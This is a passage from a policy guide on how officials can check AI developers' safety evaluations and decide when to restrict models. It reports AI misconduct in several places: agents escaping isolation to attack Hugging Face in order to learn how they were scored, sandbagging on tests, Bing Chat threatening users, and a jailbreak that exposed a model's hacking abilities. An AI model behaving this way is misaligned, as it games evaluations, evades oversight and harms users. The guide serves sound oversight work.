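| Read raw transcripts | Grading errors, refusals, broken tools, signs that the model recognised the test | Abilities the test never called on |
| Repeat the company's tests | Lucky results, faulty equipment | Flaws in the design of the test |
| Run independent tests with safeguards removed | Abilities the company failed to bring out | Abilities the testers also fail to bring out; later changes |
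| Place assessors inside the company | Later changes, risks from internal use, broken promises | Anything outside the agreed scope |

The official can do the first check without anyone's permission, by comparing the report with the company's earlier reports, its release notes and its safety framework. For example, the company might promise in its framework to run a test with the safeguards off, but cover only the version with them on in its report.

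Many frameworks are too vague for this to work well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk its developer would tolerate.

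These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and a young industry was bound to compare poorly with nuclear power. Several companies have since published fuller frameworks, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the new versions have "weak teeth", partly because some lack numerical thresholds. Vague wording also weakens SB 53, which penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, because a promise only to "consider" a pause "as appropriate" is very hard to break.

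Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. For example, an engineer might explain that the team stopped after 30 attempts because the release date had arrived. The official should talk separately to the people who ran the test and the person who approved the conclusion. In California, employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can also go to the attorney general. SB 53 forbids retaliation against them if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

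Transcripts show what the model did on each attempt. Suppose the model could not start in 12 of the 30 failures because a file would not open. Then only 18 attempts tested the ability, and the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate rises from about 10% to 15%. If there are thousands of transcripts, the official should pick a random sample instead of accepting the company's selection. If one in 20 transcripts is faulty, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty transcript.

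The Hugging Face attack shows that the records of a test can reveal behaviour and motives that nobody could work out from the final scores alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

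OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* explains that a model's performance depends partly on its "harness", the surrounding software that lets it use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. If the official repeats a test with a worse harness than the company's, a low score confirms very little. The company should therefore hand over its harness along with the questions, and the official should try at least one other harness to see whether the result changes.

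Companies' reports often mention outside reviewers without making clear what kind of review they did. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* separates independent evaluations, in which outsiders test the model, from methodology reviews, in which they assess how OpenAI measures and interprets risk. OpenAI also has subject experts try the model on tasks from their own field. A favourable methodology review is useful, but it does not mean that the reviewers reproduced any results.

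### Government tests with safeguards removed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time it signed the last three agreements. Companies also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

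This makes the model less likely to refuse the task and lets testers with security clearances use questions too dangerous to give the company. In the hacking example, CAISI could try the model on a secret military network's defences and find an ability the company had no way to test. But almost nobody else can check the work, especially now that CAISI has halted its publications.

The UK AI Security Institute, another government body, does similar work. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists it as testing cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and trying to break through safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI described findings from both institutes. CAISI had combined two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one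 business day. The UK institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

Neither institute can certify that a model is safe. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes the UK institute's warning that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The essay argues that such testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the company can carry on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous. This is a good criticism of a policy that allows any release unless testers object, but it doesn't justify doing without the tests. An agency can treat a worrying result as evidence of danger and a reassuring one as only partial evidence of safety.

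Officials should also get the testers' own report. The Future of Life Institute describes some arrangements in which the company reviews and may redact an evaluator's findings before publication, or publishes its own summary of them. If a summary leaves out the time limit or the safeguards that were on during testing, readers could take a very limited test as general reassurance.

### Assessors inside the company

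In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

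Assessors who stay for months can notice things that a two-week test would miss. In the hacking example, they might see engineers give the model a better harness after the company finished its report, or find that staff were already using the model to search for security flaws. They can also check whether the company follows its own framework.

Unlike bank examiners, who work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records, METR works at Anthropic with Anthropic's permission. An assessor who depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to publish something very damaging, even if the company has no formal veto. A regulator could reduce this pressure by appointing the assessors itself and requiring the company to explain any decision to end their access.

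Redaction is the other difficulty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists publication options that start with disclosing nothing, not even that a review took place. It also describes limits on redaction that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. A company could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The distinction is sensible, but "commercially sensitive" could cover a lot. Anthropic already gives competitive reasons for withholding some measures of how much AI speeds up its research.

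An agency can largely avoid the argument by getting the unredacted version. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that both the company and the body overseeing the evaluators receive the full findings. The public would get a structured statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. US state law gives officials less. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish if they describe and justify the redaction. They must keep the full version for five years, but the law does not require them to send it to the state.

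### Whether companies act on outside findings

Problems that evaluators find may not be fixed. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies respond to evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

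The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company publicly linked to the finding. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 (19%) of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one case involved binding action.

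The 86% figure may include flaws that companies fixed quietly, because a company that did so would count as not responding. It might have kept quiet to avoid showing attackers where the flaw had been. The research therefore can't establish how often companies act, but it does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether they have. That is a problem for an official who has to decide whether a known flaw still exists.

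An AI agency could adopt the nuclear practice of requiring an answer to every finding. It could ask for a written reply to each serious one, stating the action taken, the date and the person responsible, and then have the original testers check the repair. The reply can be confidential if publication would help attackers.

### Why the report must match the system in use

Every fix or upgrade also makes the system slightly different from the one the company tested. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a safety analysis that did not keep up with such changes.

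The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors showed both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could then activate it repeatedly in ordinary flight.

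Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would trigger.

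The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators, confirmed that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments as MCAS changed. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the larger movement, but key certification engineers said they did not. Boeing did consider the larger movement, though popular accounts sometimes suggest otherwise, and concluded that it did not make a malfunction more dangerous. The FAA was poorly placed to challenge that conclusion because different people had the relevant facts and nobody had combined them in one current document.

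In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March after similar activations. The two accidents killed 346 people.

So a report should count as evidence only about the system it describes, and the agency needs to confirm that this is the system in use. That is harder with AI models than with aircraft, because a company can change a model overnight without renaming it. A model that failed the hacking task with no internet access and a one-hour limit might succeed after an update that lets it browse the web and work all day. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each company describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, which is much the same kind of judgement that Boeing got wrong.

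An agency can ask the company to attach a short record to its report, listing:

- a digital fingerprint of the exact model files the company tested
- the safeguards, tools, time limits and harness used in the test
- every difference between that set-up and the one that customers or staff now use
- the changes that would require a new test, and who decides whether one has occurred.

If there are differences, the company should either repeat any tests those differences could affect or explain, with evidence, why the old results still hold. The agency should send the record to everyone working on the case, including its own testers, and ask for a new one whenever the company changes the model.

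## Weigh the evidence and decide when to act

By this stage an official may have a developer report, a government test, some preprints and a panel's answers, and these sources may conflict. The official has to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous, then decide whether that likelihood is high enough to justify a restriction. Scientists can help with the estimate, but the decision also depends on the burden the restriction would impose and how much harm it would prevent.

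### Trace each item to its source

EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, has general guidance on combining evidence of unequal quality. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) tells assessors to start by grouping the evidence into lines, or sets of similar items. For an AI model, these might be automated tests, uplift trials, experts' attempts to get harmful help, and records of real misuse.

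Assessors then judge each item's reliability (how close it is to being correct) and its relevance (how much it would help answer the question if it were entirely correct). A multiple-choice test can be very reliable and still reveal little about laboratory work. If items disagree after assessors account for these differences, the question may have been too broad. For example, a model might be useless to novices but very useful to trained biologists, so an official who asked only whether it "helps people make pathogens" would get contradictory results.

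Some lines of evidence answer a question only in combination. Estimating the risk to the public requires both tests of what a model can do and tests of its safeguards, so averaging them makes no sense. Missing evidence also matters, so the official should be less certain if nobody has run an uplift trial than if a trial has gone well.

The items also have to be independent, or the official will count the same evidence several times. Before the Iraq war, a US military intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, without checking whether he was truthful. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the official estimate in October 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons relied almost entirely on him. He had made up his story. His reports even made analysts more confident about Iraq's chemical weapons,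 which he did not claim to know about. CIA officers did not question him directly until May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

An AI agency could make a similar mistake with far fewer documents. Suppose it has a developer's report, a consultant's favourable review of that report, and another government's summary that cites both. If the consultant and the other government ran no tests of their own, the agency has only one set of results. Hardy and colleagues recommend going back to the original evidence instead of treating earlier assessments as evidence. If there is no time for that, assessors should at least record how the earlier assessments' questions and methods differed from their own.

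### Ask what a safe model would have produced

People tend to look for evidence that fits the answer they already favour, and often fail to notice that it fits the opposite answer just as well. To counter this, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter in Heuer's collection of articles for CIA analysts, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), suggests that analysts list every reasonable explanation, then take one item of evidence at a time and ask how likely it would be under each. For example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to show which illness.

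Suppose an official wants to know whether a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help.

| Evidence | If the model can do it | If it cannot | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces that the model is safe | Likely | Likely | Almost none |
| The model fails 30 attempts with poor tools | Fairly likely | Almost certain | Low |
| It fails 300 varied attempts by government testers with good tools and no safeguards | Unlikely | Almost certain | High |
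| Nobody reports an attack in the first month | Likely, since attackers need time and hide their work | Almost certain | Low |
| It succeeds once, and the transcript confirms this | Likely | Almost impossible | Very high |

Four of the five items look reassuring, but only the government test does much to separate the two possibilities.

Heuer also warns against ruling out deception just because there is no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave few signs. Sandbagging should therefore remain a possible explanation for a low score until someone has looked for it systematically. Once analysts reach a tentative conclusion, they should recheck the few pieces of evidence it most depends on. The EU's titanium dioxide classification failed in court because experts had not examined an assumption behind one such piece of evidence.

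### Turn a report into a probability

An official can often put rough numbers on these comparisons. Suppose, before reading a developer's report, the official thinks there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous. A safe model would get a reassuring report 95% of the time. Because the tests are fairly weak, a dangerous model would also get a reassuring report 50% of the time.

Imagine 1,000 such models. About 100 are dangerous, and 50 of those get a reassuring report. Of the 900 safe ones, 855 do. The chance that a model with a reassuring report is dangerous is therefore:

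50 ÷ (50 + 855) = 5.5%

Now suppose the tests are better, and a dangerous model would get a reassuring report only one time in ten. Then 10 of the 100 dangerous models would get one, and the chance is:

10 ÷ (10 + 855) = 1.2%

The two reports could use the same words and give the same scores even though their tests would miss a dangerous model at different rates. The details of elicitation and sample size matter so much because they affect that rate. The uplift trial described earlier, with 20 people in each group, would miss a doubling of the success rate about 72% of the time. A reassuring result from it would lower a 10% probability of such a doubling only to about 8%.

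### State probability and confidence separately

US intelligence agencies have had to base written judgements on unreviewed sources for decades. *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, contains their current rules, set by ODNI, the office that oversees them. An analyst who expresses a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
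| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike probability, describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the sources and the reasoning. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the first has much reason to be confident in that figure. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

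The rule has not ended the confusion. In a paper written around 2019 and made public in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University complain that agencies define confidence differently and that most reports seem to use "moderate" by default. Probability and confidence also depend on many of the same things. In the paper's example, analysts say that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia but that they have low confidence in this judgement. That makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

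An official can avoid much of this trouble by explaining what the confidence level means in the particular case. ICD 203 also requires analysts to separate facts from assumptions, explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, identify what would change their minds. For the weaker of the two developer reports, the wording might be:

> This model is very unlikely (about 5.5%) to be able to break into well-defended networks without human help. The agency has low confidence in this estimate because it depends on one set of company tests that nobody has repeated. The estimate assumes that a capable model would have failed these tests about half the time. If such a model would nearly always have failed them, the probability is close to 10%. One confirmed success in an independent test would raise the estimate sharply.

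The number in the first sentence is essential. "Very unlikely" sounds like a reason to do nothing, and the lowest category on the scale is too broad for severe risks. Probabilities of 1.2% and 4.9% are both "almost no chance", although the higher one might justify a restriction and the lower one might not.

### Derive the threshold for action

The threshold for action follows from comparing the cost of a restriction with the harm it would prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *C* the cost of the restriction, and *L* the loss the restriction would avert if the model is dangerous. Without the restriction, society can expect to lose *p* × *L*. With it, society pays *C* whether or not the model was dangerous. Restricting is better when:

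*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose that delaying a release for further work would cost $200 million, including the benefits that users would miss. If the model is dangerous, the delay would avert an average loss of $10 billion, after allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it. The threshold for delaying is then a 2% probability that the model is dangerous ($200 million ÷ $10 billion).

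With the weaker report, the probability is 5.5% and the expected loss from releasing the model is about $550 million. This is well above the cost of the delay, so the report does not justify inaction. With the stronger report, the probability is 1.2% and the expected loss is about $116 million, so the official should let the release go ahead.

The threshold depends as much on the measure as on the model, so officials can't judge whether the evidence is enough without naming the measure. Limiting one risky feature to approved users might cost $20 million and avert half the loss, which gives a threshold of 0.4%. That step would be worthwhile even after the stronger report. A ban costing $2 billion would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 20%.

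A further test can also be worth paying for, if its result could change the decision. In this example, the official would delay the release at the original 10%. The weaker test makes no difference, because even a reassuring result leaves the probability above 2%. The stronger one might allow a safe model to be released on time. There is a 13.5% chance that it would give a worrying result and lead to the $200 million delay, and a 1% chance that the model is dangerous but passes:

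0.135 × $200 million + 0.01 × $10 billion = $127 million

Always delaying would cost $200 million, so the test is worth up to $73 million. Low confidence is often a reason to order a test like this, because the result could change the estimate a lot, but it doesn't justify ignoring a probability that is already above the threshold.

The formula works only if the law lets the agency weigh costs, and someone has to choose the values that go into it. Hardy and colleagues say scientists should report the range of possible answers and reduce it to one only if they have agreed on a cut-off with the decision-makers.

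### See how uncertain inputs change the answer

None of these inputs is known precisely. The starting probability might come from earlier models of similar ability, or from experts who have not seen the report. Testers can estimate how often a test would miss a dangerous model by running it on models known to have the dangerous ability. The table shows the probability that a model is dangerous after a reassuring report, for a range of values, assuming that a safe model gets such a report 95% of the time.

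| Probability before the report | Tests miss 50% of dangerous models | Tests miss 25% | Tests miss 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 2.6% |

With a threshold of 2%, the report is unnecessary if the starting probability is 1%, and even the best of these tests is not good enough if it is 20%. At a starting probability of 10%, the decision changes when the tests miss about 17% of dangerous models. The share of safe models that get reassuring reports matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 95%, the two results in the original example would be 6.5% and 1.4%, and both decisions would stay the same.

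An official who thinks the tests are equally likely to miss 10% or 50% of dangerous models can use the average, 30%. That gives 3.4%, which is still above the threshold. It would be a mistake to use 10% just because nobody has proved that the figure is 50%.

Double-counting can reverse the decision as well. Three independent reports, each as weak as the first, would together lower the probability to 1.6%. If an official treats one weak report as three because a consultant and a foreign agency have repeated it, the probability will seem to fall below the threshold when it is actually still 5.5%.

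Uncertainty about the loss usually lowers the threshold. If the averted loss is equally likely to be $1 billion or $100 billion, the average is $50.5 billion and the threshold for the $200 million delay falls to 0.4%. The worst case accounts for most of that average, so an official should be able to defend both the larger figure and its probability. Otherwise anyone could justify any restriction by imagining a big enough disaster.

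### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Many people in AI policy argue that governments should hold new rules to a high standard of evidence. In 2024, several members of Congress opposed a California safety bill partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to understand how AI's risks differ from those of existing computer systems before changing the rules. Seventeen researchers wrote that a "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of risk.

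Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all of these and reply that too high a standard makes the necessary evidence harder to get. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. A clean record also reveals little about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. Some evidence may never exist, because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers in case an opponent later uses the record in court.

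Casper and colleagues separate rules on what developers may do with AI from rules on the process they must follow. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a required nutrition label is the second. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone bans, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted only one goal, a government institute for AI, as fully in place in the United States. California and New York have since passed laws that cover several others.

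This fits the threshold formula well, because a rule that imposes little burden needs only a small probability of danger to justify it. But a reporting rule averts harm only if someone reads the reports and acts on them. The paper also calls the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", which is plausible for registration but less so for yearly independent audits. It answers the objection that the rules would be too burdensome by saying that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require, but this doesn't address the burden on small companies that have made no such promises.

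Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), concludes that evidence should include modelling, simulation and history as well as harms that have already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. The report notes that oil companies' own researchers forecast global warming quite accurately decades ago, while the companies stressed uncertainty in public. It also describes how early internet engineers left security weaknesses in place, and a student's program then infected 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day in 1988.

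These cases show that a prediction can be good evidence, but they don't show how often alarming predictions turn out to be right. The warnings were correct in all three of the report's main cases (tobacco, climate and internet security). To estimate how much weight a new warning deserves, an official would also need cases in which experts feared a technology and no harm followed. The nuclear example is also a limited guide to AI, because physicists had a well-tested theory of what the weapon would do and nobody has a comparable theory of what a new AI model will be able to do.

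Acting on weak evidence has its own risks. A rule may address the wrong danger, or the companies that know most about the technology may shape it to suit themselves. Fixed costs also favour large firms. An audit costing $1 million takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 10% for one that earns $10 million. Bommasani and colleagues warn against burdens that unfairly help established companies. They also argue for acting while there is still time, because early decisions are hard to reverse. That is an equally good reason to be careful, because a bad early rule can last as long as a bad early design. Giving rules an expiry date would help prevent this.

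People on both sides have also questioned each other's motives or methods. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not name. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The ties are worth knowing about, but the researchers may still be right that the evidence is thin. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, which recommends more transparency from companies.

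The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. The seventeen researchers asked for strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and their critics agree that limited knowledge can justify postponing some restrictions. They differ mainly on how burdensome process rules are and how long a government can safely wait. The argument that nobody has observed serious misconduct by advanced models has also weakened since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

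### Decide who has to prove what

If the evidence is still inconclusive, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must show that the medicine is safe and effective, so missing evidence keeps it off the market. Under the GRAS exemption for food ingredients, missing evidence can leave a product on sale.

It helps to separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. AI developers should normally have to produce the evidence, because they profit from the release and have the model, the test results and the staff who understand them. A government that had to prove danger without access to these would usually fail, even when the danger was real.

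The duty to persuade is harder to assign. No company can prove that a model will never cause harm, and a law that required such proof would block every release. But requiring officials to show that serious harm is more likely than not sets a 50% threshold. By the formula, that is right only if the restriction would do half as much damage as it would prevent. For a catastrophe, that ratio is usually far lower, so the threshold should be too. In EU law, the precautionary principle lets authorities act on less proof, provided they have a scientific basis.

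A workable compromise is for the agency to publish the threshold and the kinds of test it will accept, and for the company to show that the probability is below the threshold. Both sides then know what evidence would settle the matter, and the agency cannot keep asking for another study each time the company delivers one.

A company's refusal to share its results is evidence of danger, though it may be weak. Suppose companies with reassuring results would refuse 20% of the time, to protect trade secrets, and companies with worrying results would refuse 60% of the time. A refusal would then raise a 10% probability of danger to 25%. If the agency offers to keep the results confidential, companies with reassuring results have less reason to refuse, so a refusal is stronger evidence of danger.

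### Added risk or sensitive capability?

Governments also have to decide which dangers justify restrictions. Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two tests in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, written days after the United States restricted two Anthropic models. Under an added-risk test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do much more than existing tools allow. Under a capability test, they ask only whether the model has a sensitive ability, such as finding security flaws, even if other models have it too.

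The case for the added-risk test is that restricting something widely available heavily burdens the company and its customers but barely hinders an attacker. This follows from the formula, since *L* includes only the loss that the restriction would avert. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on added risk. The case for the capability test is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, which may happen before officials can prove that a model adds something new. Hoefer notes that the capability test is also much easier to administer, because officials need not know what every other model in the world can do. He worries that agencies will drift towards it for that reason, although nearly every advanced model has some ability that they could call sensitive.

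The result of an added-risk test depends heavily on the baseline. The California report compares AI with earlier technologies such as search engines, while a company defending a new model may compare it with its rivals' latest releases. Suppose attackers succeed 5% of the time without AI, and each of five generations of models adds three percentage points. Together they raise the success rate to 20%, but comparing each generation with the previous one would show an increase of only three points. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would show the whole increase.

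Officials should also check whether attackers can use the supposed alternative. Restricting a model would probably achieve little if anyone can download a similar one without safeguards, but a rival's model that refuses most harmful requests is much weaker evidence against a restriction. If several companies offer models with the same ability and the government could restrict them all, it should estimate the effect of restricting them together. Otherwise each company can point to the others' models, and none will seem to add risk.

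An agency can use both tests for different measures. A sensitive capability is enough to justify modest steps such as further testing, stronger security and incident reports, which are worthwhile even when harm is unlikely. Delays and bans need evidence of added risk. Hoefer points out that the US government already tests advanced models but has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Without one, a company cannot know what result would stop its release, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials have treated two similar models alike.

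## Decide before review is finished, and keep a record

When the United States restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the models had been out for three days. If the danger was real, officials had no time to convene a panel, and US peer-review rules make exceptions for such cases. But officials who act before review is finished can still record what the evidence is, how far anyone has checked it and when the decision expires. For this order, the government made none of that information public.

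### The warning from Amazon

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had filters meant to block help with hacking. Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block.

Amazon raised the matter with Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials and then with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the subject came up on a call arranged for another purpose. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports instead that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. Knowing which is right would be useful, because a government that asks companies for complaints about a model will usually get some.

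Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a reason to keep quiet, which makes its warning more credible. But Amazon also sells its own AI models.

It is hard to establish what officials had seen by the next day. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, and felt they had "proof". In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), another official said the government did its own tests, but the article does not give a date for them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, with little influence on the decision.

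Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that officials had evaluated the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

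### What the letter ordered

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

A US official told Axios that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called about this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that the goal was to take the models offline. If that is true, the government wanted a broader measure than the letter described. Anyone judging whether the order was proportionate should therefore consider the shutdown rather than a ban on foreign users.

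Two news agencies saw the letter and described it differently. Bloomberg, in an article carried by Business Standard, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that he cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts can be right if Lutnick stated the legal conclusion without the facts behind it. That would also fit Anthropic's complaint, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

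An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. An expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power to impose interim controls.

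The main legal objection is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send requests to it over the internet, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access of this kind is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department didn't already have it. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, given what the models can reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. A customer with employees in Canada has sued.

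### Five reasons and a rebuttal

Officials gave the press at least five reasons for the order, nearly all of them anonymously.

- The jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Administration officials said this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, adding that Amazon and five other companies had found the workaround.
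- Anthropic would not fix it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this accusation publicly. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".
- Officials no longer trusted Anthropic to control access. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story, reports that they had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model and then learned of about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China.
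- A China-linked group had already got into Mythos. This comes from a single source in Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said nobody had raised it in their conversations about the order.
- The government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own defences, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

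Each of these might justify a restriction, but the restrictions would differ and should end at different times. A better filter would address the first but not the fifth. Because the government never published its own list, no one, including Anthropic, could tell what it would take to get the models back.

Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find, and that officials had given only verbal evidence. It also objected that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in some narrow way, so the same standard would stop all new releases. Anthropic said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that it had government approval to release Fable 5. An official replied that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

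Over 100 security specialists and executives supported the company in an open letter. They argued that several other models could do the same work, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Many of them defend networks for a living and wanted the models back. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, seems to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi quotes her as saying that its findings should never have triggered an export control. Her statement is better evidence than the letter, though she had already taken a side by then.

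### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for this (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). His letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government cared most about who the users were.

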